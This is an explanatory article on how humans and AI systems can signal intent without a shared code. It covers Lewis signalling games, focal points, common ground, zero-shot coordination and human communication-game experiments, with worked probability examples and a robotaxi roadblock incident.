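# Shared Signals for Intent Between Humans and AI Without Prior Conventions

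## What does it mean to signal intent without a convention?

Signalling intent without a convention means conveying what one wants done, or what one is about to do, to someone with whom one has no agreed code. This is harder than the usual case, in which people tell each other what they want in a language they both already know. Philosophers took up the problem to explain how words could have acquired meanings before anyone had words to agree on them with. AI researchers now face it because their systems share roads and workplaces with people who have never dealt with such machines.

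A signal is an act or mark that someone produces to inform someone else. Intent is what the sender wants done or is about to do, as distinct from where things are or what they are called. A convention is a pairing of signals with meanings that works because each party expects the other to follow it, even though another pairing would have worked as well.

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris when a driverless Waymo taxi reached the stopped line. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and paused, the officers closed the gap, and the car settled back into its lane. The officers used the position of their vehicles to signal that traffic should stay behind them. For the people watching, the only sign of whether the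 car would push through or give way was how it crept forward. Human drivers know roughly what a police roadblock means, so this isn't a pure case of signalling without a convention, but the officers had no code they could count on the car to follow. Two weeks later, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over closed freeway lanes and intersections that people direct by hand, according to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

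### Lewis's signalling game

The standard model of the problem is a two-player game from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Skyrms (2008) describes it in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*. Nature picks one of *n* states, and only the sender sees which. The sender then sends one of *n* signals. The receiver sees the signal and picks one of *n* acts. Exactly one act is right for each state. Both players get 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise.

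A sender's strategy is a function from states to signals, and a receiver's is a function from signals to acts. Skyrms writes a round as a triple ⟨*s*ᵢ, *m*ⱼ, *a*ₖ⟩, where the payoff is 1 when *i* = *k*. The payoff does not depend on the signal's index, *j*, so no signal suits any state better than another. This is how the model represents the absence of a prior convention. The game becomes one about intent if the state is what the sender wants done.

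Lewis called a pair of strategies a signalling system if the receiver responds correctly to every state. The sender and receiver can also get stuck with less successful strategies. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender ignores the state, the receiver ignores the signal and does whatever suits the most common state, and neither can do better by changing alone. With three or more states, there can also be partial pooling, where the sender uses one signal for two states and the receiver's response is right for only one of them. If there are three equally likely states, such a pair succeeds two times in three and may never improve.

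How often this happens depends on seemingly minor details. Skyrms reports that populations whose members copy successful strategies almost always arrive at a signalling system when there are two equally likely states. With three states, or two that are not equally likely, a non-negligible share of starting points leads to some form of pooling. Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern when people played the game. Small groups quickly settled on meanings in the simplest version, but were less likely to do so with more states or unequal odds.

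### Six codes, all equally good

Suppose a road worker needs to tell a delivery robot at a blocked lane to wait, pass or turn back. The worker has three cards, showing a circle, a square and a triangle, none of which has an agreed meaning yet. A perfect code gives each intent its own card, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 perfect codes. If the worker has settled on circle for "wait", square for "pass" and triangle for "turn back", the robot could still be using any of the six.

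| Robot's reading of the circle | Of the square | Of the triangle | Intents it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | pass | turn back | 3 |
| wait | turn back | pass | 1 |
| pass | wait | turn back | 1 |
| turn back | pass | wait | 1 |
| pass | turn back | wait | 0 |
| turn back | wait | pass | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6 out of a possible 18, so two strangers who each pick a perfect code at random succeed one time in three. Their codes match completely only one time in six.

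With *n* intents there are *n*! perfect codes. If the receiver's code is random, it is equally likely to assign the sender's signal to any of the *n* acts, whichever signal the sender chose, so the intent gets through with probability 1/*n*. Until something links the two codes, the receiver would do just as well by ignoring the signal and guessing, however carefully each party designed its own code.

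To link them, both parties need only see the outcome of each round and stick to whatever works. One success then leaves only (*n* − 1)! possible codes, and the next new intent gets through with probability 1/(*n* − 1). For the worker and the robot, the second intent has a 1/2 chance of getting through, and the third is certain to.

Other kinds of information can point to a code before the first round. An arrow on a card, for example, would resemble one of the intents. Or one signal might carry a smaller penalty when the sender wants a particular thing. Skyrms works through a two-state case in which each signal carries no penalty in its own state and a penalty of 0.3 in the other. The pooling equilibrium disappears, but the back-to-front code remains stable, even though the sender incurs the penalty every time. So a penalty can point to the better code without making a pair abandon the worse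 one.

### Focal points, conventions and common ground

A tie-breaker helps only if both parties notice it and each has some reason to think the other is using it too. Three ideas describe how this can happen. The oldest, in its modern form, is the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that stands out, so that people who cannot confer tend to choose it. In a famous example from *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), a couple lose each other in a department store and both head for the lost-and-found. This works only if the store has just one. Schelling makes the same point with a map on which two people have to find each other. If the map shows three houses and none stands out, their chance of meeting at a house is one in three, and they face the same problem as the robot.

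One of Schelling's informal experiments closely resembles the case of the six codes. Three players each had to write down the letters A, B and C in some order, and they won money only if all three lists matched. There are six orders, so players who chose at random would all agree one time in 36. Of Schelling's respondents, 9 of 12 in the role of A, 10 of 12 in the role of B and 14 of 16 in the role of C wrote ABC. Trios drawn at random, with one respondent from each role, would have agreed a little over half the time. Most respondents in the role of C chose ABC even though that order gave them the smallest prize.

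Different people find different options obvious. In the 1950s Schelling asked people, many of them students at Yale, where they would try to meet a stranger in New York. A large share chose the clock at Grand Central's information desk, where students at New England's single-sex colleges used to meet their dates. Schelling told Steelman (2005), in *Thomas Schelling*, that later students "almost never" gave that answer. An AI system may have read about the clock many times and still not treat it as the obvious place to meet.

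Conventions carry less of this risk, because they rest on experience of what others do. Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation, in a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes in full. Everyone conforms to the regularity and expects the others to conform. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes, and wants everyone to conform provided that at least all but one do. There must also be a rival regularity that would have worked on the same terms, and all of this must be common knowledge in the group. For example, when a phone call drops, both people get a busy signal if they both redial, and nothing happens if they both wait. *David Lewis on Convention*, by Lepore and Stone, recounts that in Oberlin, where Lewis grew up, the person who had placed the call rang back, though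 the opposite rule would have worked equally well.

*Convention for One (2026)* calls Lewis's account arguably still the received view in philosophy, though critics have disputed nearly every clause of it. Lepore and Stone point out that honeybees match dances to nectar sources without any convention in Lewis's sense, because the bees may have little alternative. The same difficulty arises for machines, since it is unclear whether a trained neural network expects anything of its partner or is more like the bee. Researchers who train artificial agents mostly set this question aside and call a pairing a convention if it is arbitrary and works only with partners who learned the same one, which is good enough for measuring success.

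Common ground is what both parties know, and know that they both know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the second condition with an example. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now know about her visit, but neither can assume that the other knows. If she had sent one email to both of them, her visit would have been common ground between them.

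Taken literally, the definition never ends, since each person must also know that the other knows that they know, and so on. The psychologist Herbert Clark, writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, counts 30 propositions for two people after four levels. Lewis's solution was a shared basis, an event such as a spoken agreement that shows each party both the fact and that the other is aware of it. Eye contact between a pedestrian and a driver is a basis of this kind. When Waymo's service opened in San Antonio, the City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026) noted that its cars detect pedestrians all around them, then asked how people should deal with a car that has no driver to make eye contact with. The car may well have detected the pedestrian, but the pedestrian has no way of knowing that, so the two are in the same position as Fred and Barney with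 their separate emails.

### Degrees of having no convention

"No prior convention" nearly always means no convention for the task at hand. Schelling's respondents had not agreed on how to order three letters, but they relied on alphabetical order, itself a convention. How much else the parties share varies a great deal, and this affects what an experiment can show.

In the most minimal case, the two parties share no symbols and almost nothing else. Computer models of emergent communication, in which artificial agents learn to develop a code without being given a language, start close to this case. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) describes the usual set-up, in which the agents' first signals and actions are accidental and rewards gradually shape both. Psychologists also remove words when they have people invent signals from scribbles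 or moves on a grid. But their subjects have human bodies and a lifetime of practice at guessing what other people intend, so these experiments don't reach the minimal case.

A pair may instead lack symbols but perceive the same scene and share a goal. The pedestrian and the car are usually in this position, as are people watching a robot arm to see what it will reach for. Other examples are grid games in which both players can see the board and tests of zero-shot coordination, which means succeeding with a new partner without practicing together. The partners in those tests know the same rules and earn the same rewards.

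Or the parties may share a language but have no agreed name for the thing in front of them. Psychologists study this with reference games, in which one partner describes or signals an item and the other has to pick it out from several. The items are often odd shapes that have no names. Most experiments on mixed pairs (one human and one AI system) are of this kind. The AI is typically a language model, which developers train to predict text and then usually to follow instructions.

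Clark doubts that sharing a language gives a person and a chatbot much common ground, because a chatbot has no biography and belongs to no community except "English speakers". On this view, a nuclear physicist will wonder whether a chatbot can discuss leptons. This looks out of date as a claim about what chatbots know, but it holds up better as a claim about what people can take for granted, which is what common ground depends on.

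These degrees can't be ranked on a single scale. Two people on the telephone share a language but no view of the scene, while the officers and the taxi on Interstate 280 shared a view of the scene but no language.

### Intent is more than a name

Reference games are popular partly because they are easy to score by checking whether the receiver picked the right picture. Intent is harder to determine, and Lewis's game helps less than it might. Lepore and Stone illustrate this with the story of Paul Revere, in which the sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern in the belfry if the British are coming by land and two if by sea. One lantern could mean "the British are coming by land" or "prepare the land defences". The payoffs are identical on both readings, so the model cannot distinguish them. In real life, the two readings have different consequences as soon as something unexpected happens.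 If Revere had learned that the land defenders had fled, a report would have left him free to try something else, but an order would not.

Zubek and colleagues think that research on artificial agents has drifted towards description. They argue that most models treat meaning as a mapping from signals to objects and neglect the use of signals to influence what someone does. They trace part of the drift with a word count. Lewis's 1969 book uses "coordination" 138 times and "information" 11 times, while Skyrms's 2010 book on signals uses them 7 and 358 times. They also cite Wittgenstein's builder, who calls out for a stone of a certain shape and gets it from an assistant. Naming the stone is enough only because both men already know that the assistant's job is to pass it. Without that knowledge, the assistant could identify the right stone and still not know whether to fetch it, move it or keep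 clear of it. So a good score in a reference game shows that a pair can agree on which object is meant, but not whether they could agree on what to do with it.

### What counts as reliable

Reliability has four parts: how far success exceeds chance, how long the pair takes to reach that level, whether success continues with a new partner, and whether the partners notice their errors.

Chance is 1/*n* only when all *n* intents are equally likely. If the road worker wants the robot to wait eight times out of ten, a robot that always waits and never looks at a card scores 80 per cent. This is a pooling equilibrium, but from the score alone it looks like communication. The fair baseline is the best score a receiver could get without seeing the signal.

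Experimenters usually measure time in rounds. A pair that needs thirty rounds to establish a signal may be useful in a warehouse where the same two work together for months, but a pedestrian at a crossing gets only one round of a few seconds.

Artificial agents have done worst when their partner changes. Developers often train them by self-play, in which an agent learns with copies of itself or is tested with the partner it learned with. Cross-play pairs it with an agent trained separately. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination (2021)* gives the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving. In self-play, each pair learns at random to swerve left or right, and never crashes. In cross-play, the robots crash half the time, which is the 1/*n* rule with *n* = 2. In the same way, agents that had each mastered one of the six card codes would fall from a perfect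 score to one in three.

Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, named the problem zero-shot coordination and proposed a training method for it. As *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains, their version assumes that the partners are rational and work from the same minimal assumptions. The partners are therefore not total strangers in the way a passer-by is, who has not agreed to any such conditions.

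In Lewis's game, both players learn from the payoff immediately whether the signal worked. Outside the game, a sender and receiver may find out late or never, and if they are stuck in partial pooling, the receiver can go on misreading the same intent indefinitely. (A misreading occurs when a receiver takes a signal or instruction to mean something the sender did not intend.) People can easily guard against this by checking before they act. In a conversation that Clark cites, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She isn't sure she heard him properly, so she asks "Have a car?" and waits for him to confirm the question before answering that they don't. The officers on Interstate 280 also caught their misreading, but only after the taxi had started to move.

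## How quickly do people build a signal system from nothing?

Two adults who cannot speak or write to each other usually work out a code within an hour or two, though quick pairs need only fifteen minutes and some pairs never manage it. Psychologists learned this from games in which two people at separate computers have to end up in the same place, or on the same colour, with almost no way to communicate. Several of these games concern intent, because the players have to tell each other where they are about to go.

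### Four rooms and a fading pad

In Galantucci's *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems* (2005), two players each steered a character around four connected rooms. Each room had an icon on its floor: a triangle, a hexagon, a flower or a circle. Players saw only the room their own character was in. The characters started every round in different rooms, and the pair won if they ended up in the same room with each having changed rooms at most once. A pair that exchanged no information could expect to win half the time.

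Pairs could not expect to succeed by guessing. Each pair started with 50 points and needed 100. Its score rose by 2 for each round it won and dropped by 4 for each round it lost and by 1 for every minute, so it had to win more than two-thirds of its rounds just to keep its score from falling.

The players could communicate only by drawing with a stylus on a small pad. Whatever either of them drew appeared on both screens but soon faded. The pad registered only sideways movements of the stylus, while the trace slid steadily downwards like the line on a seismograph. A stylus held still drew a vertical line, and a circle came out as a wave. Letters, numerals and most pictures were unrecognisable, so players couldn't fall back on symbols they already knew. Galantucci didn't ask them to communicate, only to reach 100 points as soon as possible.

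Nine of the ten pairs built a signal system within three hours, taking 76 minutes on average. The fastest took 15 minutes and the slowest 160. The slowest pair arguably shouldn't count, because the experimenter had to keep prompting one of its players, who ignored the pad for most of the first hour ("You cannot use your brain to decide; it's luck") and later suspected the partner of losing on purpose. Excluding that pair, eight of the ten pairs succeeded unaided, in just over 65 minutes on average.

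Afterwards, Galantucci had those eight pairs play for five minutes without the pad and five minutes with it. They lost 16.5 points on average without it and gained 22.5 with it, so their success depended mostly on the signals. Two pairs still stayed above zero without the pad by moving predictably. In one of them, a player never moved left, and the partner learned to guess where that player would go.

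### Using and naming

Pairs developed their codes in two ways, which Galantucci calls naming and learning by using. In learning by using, a player might see an unfamiliar squiggle, move to another room more or less at random and find the partner there. The player can now connect the squiggle with that room, though it could be the room's name, a report of a move or a request. The player can then draw the same squiggle and watch where the partner goes. Over many rounds the pair builds a shared code this way, mostly by trial and error and without either player being aware of how it is happening.

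Four pairs built their signal systems deliberately. When a round ended with both characters in the same room, one player would draw a sign, sometimes bumping their character against the icon on the floor to show what the sign meant. The two then stopped playing and toured the other rooms, agreeing on a sign for each. They could take as long as they liked because a new round began only when both characters stepped onto marked squares.

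Naming was much faster. The four pairs that used it needed 15, 27, 37 and 48 minutes, while the four that learned signals by using them, without help, needed 80, 90, 92 and 135. This is weak evidence about the method itself, because there were few pairs and they chose their own method. Quicker players may have been more likely to think of naming. Naming also requires both parties to be in the same place, attending to the same thing, with time to spare.

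Explicit negotiation doesn't help everyone either. *Experimental Semiotics*, a 2012 review of this line of research by Galantucci, Garrod and Roberts, notes that the players' characters had a visible front and back, so a player could "point" at a door by facing it and rocking to and fro. Many players got no benefit from this.

The codes varied. Three pairs numbered the rooms and drew a room's number in strokes, though they didn't all count in the same order. One pair drew a dash for each corner of the icon on the room's floor, and three others roughly sketched the icon's shape. The remaining two drew a line on the left or right of the panel to show which side of the map they meant. This last code doesn't distinguish the upper room from the lower one, yet the pairs that used it did very well, because players could also use their own location to work out the room. A player on the left who saw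 a line on the left knew that the partner had to be in the other left-hand room, since the two characters never started a round in the same place.

Very different codes worked about equally well, as one would expect of conventions. But every pair based its code on something both players already knew, such as numbers, the icons or the map.

### Where I am and where I am going

A sign for a room doesn't show whether the sender is there now or is about to go there. Most pairs used timing to tell the difference. When a player drew two signs in quick succession, the partner took the first as the player's current room and the second as the room the player meant to move to.

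The pair that failed never solved this problem. Player B used the same sign sometimes for the current room and sometimes for the intended one, apparently without realising that Player A could not tell which. B often drew the sign for a room and then left that room, sending A to the wrong place. Once A began using B's signs consistently, B misread them too. A tried many times to settle what the signs meant, but B took up none of these attempts. Galantucci stopped the session after more than 160 minutes, with the score near zero and A no longer cooperating.

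The players in this pair could connect signs with rooms, but they had trouble signalling intent because they could not tell a report from an announcement.

Galantucci and colleagues attribute many such failures to egocentrism, meaning that players did not consider what their partner could see. Some drew a line downwards for "going down" and upwards for "going up", although both strokes produced the same mark on both screens. Others left the pad alone for as long as two hours while their partner kept trying to start an exchange. Some of these silent players used their partner's signs, so they understood what the signs were for, but it did not occur to them to send any back.

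Even a settled sign could change from a description to a request. In a follow-up game with nine rooms, the two characters had to catch a prey by entering its room together, and they lost points if they met anywhere else. Players who found the prey drew the sign for that room, and the sign came to mean roughly "come here, I've found it". After that, players could no longer use the sign just to report their location, because their partner would come and they would both lose points.

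### When nobody has said that a movement is a signal

People using Galantucci's pad didn't have to show that their marks were messages, because a mark on a panel meant for drawing is obviously a message, even if nobody knows what it means. Thom Scott-Phillips illustrates this difficulty in The Psychologist with someone tilting a coffee cup to ask for more. The tilt has to show both that the drinker wants coffee and that the drinker is trying to tell someone. In person, eye gaze and body language usually convey the second.

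In *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009) designed a game without those cues, the embodied communication game. Each player moves a stick figure around a box of four coloured squares. Both players can see both boxes and the figures' movements, but each sees only the colours in their own box. They score a point if they finish on the same colour. A computer recolours the squares at random each round, ensuring that the boxes share at least one colour. There is no pad and no fixed sender. Players can communicate only through the same moves that take their figures to a square, and they can't trace letters because the figures jump from the centre of one square to the centre of another. A pair's final score is its longest unbroken run of points, so scattered lucky guesses count for little.

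In 40 minutes of play, seven of twelve pairs managed to communicate. Their longest runs ranged from 14 to 83 points, compared with 3 to 7 for the other five pairs.

Five of the seven successful pairs started with a default colour, usually red, which both players headed for whenever they had it. This involved no communication yet, and it could work in only about half of the rounds, because each box lacks any given colour almost a third of the time. A player with no red square would then move in an unusual way, such as shuttling back and forth along one side of the box or running a loop around it. At first this movement meant only "no red". The partner noticed and chose another colour, and after a few misses the two settled on one, such as blue. The movement then came to mean "blue". Once they had signals for two colours, the players easily added signs for the others.

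To check that the default mattered, Scott-Phillips and colleagues ran the game again with one change. A colour that had just earned a point was never available to both players in the next round, so a default colour alone could not win twice in a row. The codes from the first version would have worked just as well here, but only two of twelve new pairs developed one. The difference is large but, with so few pairs, only just statistically significant.

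The researchers also looked for attempts to signal, which they identified by repetitive movements that a player kept up over two consecutive rounds. They found attempts in 17 of the 24 pairs. The partner noticed the signal in all six of the pairs that already had a default colour, but in only three of the other eleven. A player who expects the other to walk straight to red has a reason to wonder about a detour that would otherwise look like more aimless wandering. The measure somewhat overstates the contrast, since it counts a signal as noticed only if the pair went on to build a code with it. A player who recognised a message but never worked out its meaning would count as having missed it.

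A sign for each colour was not enough for a high score, because the sender couldn't tell whether the partner had that colour. The best pairs learned to answer each other's proposals. If one player proposed green and the other had none, the second player replied with the sign for a different colour, and they continued until they found one they shared. Among the nine pairs that succeeded in either version, those that began answering each other earlier tended to have longer runs, with a correlation of about 0.75.

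Pairs chose red as their first colour more often than chance would predict. Scott-Phillips and colleagues attribute this to a bias in human colour perception, which gave the players a little common ground before they had communicated. A partner with a different kind of vision might not have that advantage.

### Fixed roles and easier success

In the tacit communication game, by contrast, the players know from the start who is signalling. *Exploring the cognitive infrastructure of communication* (De Ruiter, Noordzij and colleagues, 2010) introduced the game to study how people communicate when they have no code. Two players each control a shape on a grid of nine squares. Only the sender sees the goal, which shows where both shapes should end up and which way they should face. The sender has to reach the correct square while showing the receiver where to go.

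*Sources of variability in human communicative skills* (Volman, Noordzij and Toni, 2012) describes the game in detail, as played by 27 pairs of male students. The sender could study the goal for as long as he liked, but then had five seconds to move. The receiver watched, planned his own move and had another five seconds to make it. Both then learned whether they had matched the goal. In one kind of problem, the sender's shape had fewer distinguishable rotations than the receiver's, so he couldn't turn it to show how the receiver's should face. He could show that the receiver's triangle should point towards the inside of the board by stepping onto the next square in that direction. When the triangle had to point off the board, there was no square to step onto, so the pair had to invent another signal.

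De Ruiter and colleagues call their players "remarkably successful", particularly when senders got feedback from receivers. Senders communicated through parts of a movement that did not help bring their own shape to its goal. In Volman and colleagues' version, the experimenters had pairs practise on the easier problems until they solved ten in a row, and all 27 pairs did so in a training session of about half an hour. Because pairs had to keep practising until they succeeded, this is better evidence of how quickly people can build a signal system than of how many would give up if left alone.

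Scott-Phillips and colleagues give two reasons why this game is so much easier than theirs. Receivers in this game know that the sender is trying to tell them something, and a movement can resemble its meaning. For example, a sender who goes to the receiver's square and pauses there has more or less shown the receiver where to go.

Both players took longer to plan when problems were difficult. Galantucci and colleagues report that when one player took more care over a hard message, the other did not need less time to think. Sending and receiving may also call on different abilities. Volman and colleagues gave their players a battery of psychological tests and found that success with new signals depended on a combination of the sender's ability to understand intentions and the receiver's ability to recognise patterns, with no single trait accounting for most of it.

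### Children with the sound switched off

All of these players had decades of practice in communicating. *Young children spontaneously recreate core properties of language in a new modality* (Bohn, Kachel and Tomasello, 2019) describes how German children handled a similar problem. Two children sat in different rooms, linked by video, and one had to get the other to choose the correct picture out of five. They first played with the sound on. Then an experimenter cut the sound and told them they would play the same game in a different way, but didn't mention gestures.

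Most six-year-olds began miming at the first picture. Four-year-olds usually needed a prompt from an adult, but once they had the idea, they applied it to new pictures. In a follow-up with an adult partner, three-year-olds needed a fresh prompt for every new picture. The children receiving the gestures understood them at a high rate from the start, because a mime that looks like its subject needs little negotiation. When the children swapped roles, they tended to copy the gestures they had just seen, including small details.

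Bohn and colleagues also included a plain white picture. The children conveyed it by standing still or shaking their heads, and every group of receivers except the four-year-olds before the swap chose it more often than chance would predict, presumably by ruling out the other pictures. When older children had to distinguish pictures such as a big duck and a small duck, they often combined separate gestures for "big" and "duck". Eight-year-olds did this most when they had to show who was chasing whom.

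All this took less than half an hour. It is evidence about naming pictures, though, and not about announcing plans.

With use, the gestures became quicker and looked less like what they represented, though most remained easy to recognise. In a test of whether understanding would survive a larger change, an adult shortened and altered a set of gestures until they no longer resembled anything. Children who had watched the change happen still chose the correct picture more often than chance, and did better than children who saw only the final versions. So a newcomer may not understand a code that is clear to the two people who developed it.

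### Stretching a code to new meanings

To test whether a four-room code could be extended, Galantucci gave a nine-room prey game to the eight pairs that had solved the first game unaided. All of them solved it within an hour, in 26.5 minutes on average. This was partly because the game was easier, but the pairs also kept most of their old code and built on it. One pair kept its signs for the original four rooms and added a vertical stroke meaning roughly "below", so a room's sign plus the stroke meant the room beneath it.

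A third game, with sixteen rooms and enemies that chased the characters, was harder. Two of the eight pairs hadn't finished it when time ran out. One of these two had signs for fourteen of the rooms and one for the enemy, while a pair that finished in 62 minutes had agreed on only seven. The faster pair had divided up the search so well that it rarely needed to signal. One pair kept using its original code of counting strokes, drawing up to sixteen for a single room, long after both players could see that this was impractical.

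Much more data exist on how people extend existing words to new things, because experimenters can recruit hundreds of people online to describe odd shapes. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) studied 151 pairs of English speakers. The shapes were tangrams, which are figures made of simple geometric pieces. A tangram might look like a person walking, a dog, or nothing in particular. Each player first described 20 tangrams alone. The pair then played a reference game by text chat with ten different tangrams. Five of these were targets in all five blocks of the game, and the other five were targets only once. Finally, the players described the original 20 again, this time for each other.

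During the game, the pairs became faster, briefer and more accurate, mainly with the five repeated figures. The new question was whether they would also come to agree about figures they had never discussed. If a phrase like "happy dog" works like a proper name, it applies to only one figure and doesn't help the partners agree about others. But if the players have come to see the shapes in a similar way, their agreement should extend to similar-looking figures.

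Partners' descriptions of similar-looking figures also became more alike, but only slightly. Ji and colleagues measured similarity by using a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, so that identical descriptions score 1. On this scale, the gain was about 0.03. Part of it may have arisen because players were writing for nobody in particular before the game and for a partner who had to guess afterwards. If the conversation was responsible, the gain should be larger for figures resembling the five repeated ones. The estimated difference was only about 0.01, with an interval that reached zero, although a second statistical test favoured a real difference.

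The more an undiscussed figure resembled one from the game, the more the partners agreed about it. This link was stronger after the game than before, which further supports the idea that the conversation mattered. But these players already shared a language and were choosing names, so the experiment doesn't show that a pair who had invented a movement for "wait" would understand a variation of it as "wait longer".

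### Carrying a code to a new partner

People are cautious about using a private code with strangers. In 1992, Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark had speakers describe the same figures to one listener for six rounds, and the descriptions got shorter. When a new listener came in, the speakers went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again. Communities do still develop common codes. In 2010, Nicolas Fay and colleagues had groups of eight people play a drawing game in pairs until everyone had played with everyone else. Players started afresh with each of their first few partners, but later began reusing drawings that had worked before, and the group gradually converged on the same ones.

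Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, recount both experiments, warning that the second had only four groups, and propose a single model that accounts for both patterns. In this model, a person estimates both what a particular partner means by each signal and what people in general mean by it. The model is hierarchical because the general estimate informs the particular ones, and Bayesian because the person starts with prior expectations and revises them as evidence arrives.

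The central formula is

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

φₖ is the code of partner *k*, Θ describes the codes one can expect across the community, and Dₖ records what the speaker meant, what the speaker said and what the listener chose in past exchanges with partner *k*. The left-hand side is how strongly to believe in a given combination of φₖ and Θ after seeing Dₖ. It is proportional to the product of how well φₖ predicts Dₖ, how common φₖ would be in a community described by Θ, and how plausible Θ was before seeing Dₖ.

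A simplified case shows why the model predicts caution at first and confidence later. Suppose the road worker with three cards knows which of the six perfect codes one delivery robot uses. The worker thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that every robot has the same code. Otherwise, each robot has one of the six at random. The chance that the next robot shares the first one's code is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6, or 25 per cent. If it does, the chance that every robot has that code rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.25, or 40 per cent, and the worker can repeat the calculation for the robot after that.

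| Robots so far, all with the same code | Chance that the code is universal | Chance that the next robot uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 80% | 83% |
| 4 | 96% | 97% |

The worker would be unwise to rely on the code after one robot, but after four, starting again would waste time. In this simplified case, a single robot with a different code would rule out a universal code. In the full model, Θ also covers how much partners vary, so one odd partner only weakens the expectation of a shared code. The model can also include layers for subgroups. A worker who knew that two robots came from the same factory would reasonably expect them to share a code from the start.

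Hawkins and colleagues add three assumptions about how people learn. Recent exchanges count for more than old ones, so early mistakes fade. A speaker who uses one word for a thing probably doesn't use another word for it, which lets the listener rule out meanings that nobody has mentioned. And the two parties must get some feedback about whether they understood each other, since otherwise they have only their prior expectations. Even with feedback, an error can leave them with different meanings for the signal, because the listener learns what the speaker meant by it while the speaker learns what the listener took it to mean.

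The model concerns names for objects, but its mathematics would apply equally well to intents. The harder requirement is that the learner must already have the right meaning among the possibilities, because no amount of evidence will make a meaning more likely if the learner isn't considering it. Player B in Galantucci's failed pair seems never to have considered that a partner might be unable to tell "I am here" from "I am going there".

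### Time and failure compared

| Study | What the pair had to work with | Time | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galantucci, four rooms | A drawing pad that blocked letters and most pictures | 15 to 160 minutes, 76 on average | 1 pair in 10, plus 1 that needed help |
| Scott-Phillips and colleagues, first version | Only the moves of the game | 40 minutes allowed | 5 pairs in 12 |
| Scott-Phillips and colleagues, second version | The same, but a default colour could not win twice running | 40 minutes allowed | 10 pairs in 12 |
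| Volman and colleagues, easier problems | Only the moves of the game, but with fixed roles | About 30 minutes of training | None in 27, with practice until success |
| Bohn and colleagues, children's gestures | Full view of each other's bodies | Under 30 minutes, often at the first picture for six-year-olds | Younger children needed prompts |

The averages slightly overstate how quickly people succeed, because Galantucci's 76 minutes excludes the pair that was still failing after more than 160 minutes. Failures were rarer when signals could resemble their meanings and when receivers knew that someone was signalling. The table can't prove that these two things made the difference, because most of the games differ in too many other ways. Only the two versions of the embodied game differ in a single rule, and one had twice as many failures as the other. Experimenters who pair people with AI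 systems often use human pairs as their baseline, which in these games ranges from near-perfect success to failure in five pairs out of six.

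## How can a signal be understood on first use?

People can understand a signal they have never seen before if the situation leaves only one sensible reading. Galantucci's pairs needed about an hour to build a code, partly because nothing in the game hinted at what a squiggle meant. Psychologists at the University of Warwick designed a game with many more hints, in which the same white disc could mean "open this box" in one round and "open the other boxes" in the next.

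### Two bananas and a scorpion

Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (*Instantaneous Conventions*, 2016) had 22 students play a game in pairs over networked computers. Both players saw the same three boxes from opposite sides. Each box held either a banana to collect or a scorpion to avoid. Only the sender could see inside the boxes, and only the receiver could open them, using one axe per box. The sender could communicate only by placing tokens on top of boxes. Players had a new anonymous partner in each of the 64 rounds, so no pair could build a private code, though a habit could spread through the group.

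Shadows on the ground showed how many bananas and scorpions there were, but not what each box held. In half the rounds, a wall hid these shadows from the receiver, and the sender could see this. The numbers of tokens, bananas and axes also varied between one and two.

With one banana and one token, senders almost always put the token on the banana. With two bananas and two tokens, they marked both bananas 98 per cent of the time. But with two bananas, two axes and only one token, they put the token on the scorpion 91 per cent of the time, and receivers most often opened the two unmarked boxes. The practice rounds had all involved a single banana, so any habit the players had picked up would have favoured marking a banana. Even so, both senders and receivers most often chose the reversed meaning the first time they met this kind of round, and it did not become significantly more common later.

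This is a signal of intent in a modest sense, since the token indicates what the receiver should do. As with Paul Revere's lantern, the payoffs can't show whether players took the token as an instruction ("don't open this") or a report ("here's a scorpion").

### Working out the better code

Two strangers could arrive at the same code by working out what each signal would earn. Suppose a banana is worth 1 point and a scorpion loses 2. If the sender marks a banana, the receiver can open that box and earn 1. A second box would be equally likely to hold the other banana or the scorpion, so opening it would be worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −0.5 on average, and the receiver should stop after the first. If the sender marks the scorpion instead, the receiver can open both of the other boxes and earn 2. The exact penalty hardly matters, because marking a banana would earn only 1.5 on average even if scorpions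 carried no penalty.

If the receiver has only one axe, either code earns the pair 1 point. The wall keeps the receiver from knowing whether there are one or two bananas. Always marking a banana still earns the pair 1 point, while always marking a scorpion earns 2 points when there are two bananas but loses 1 point when there is one, for an average of 0.5.

| Round with two bananas and one token | Points from marking a banana | Points from marking a scorpion | How often senders marked the scorpion |
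|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes, no wall | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| One axe, no wall | 1 | 1 | 32% |
| Two axes, wall | 1 | 0.5 (averaged over one and two bananas) | 48% |

The first two rows fit the arithmetic well. When the codes tie, most senders go back to marking what they want the receiver to take, which is presumably the simpler idea.

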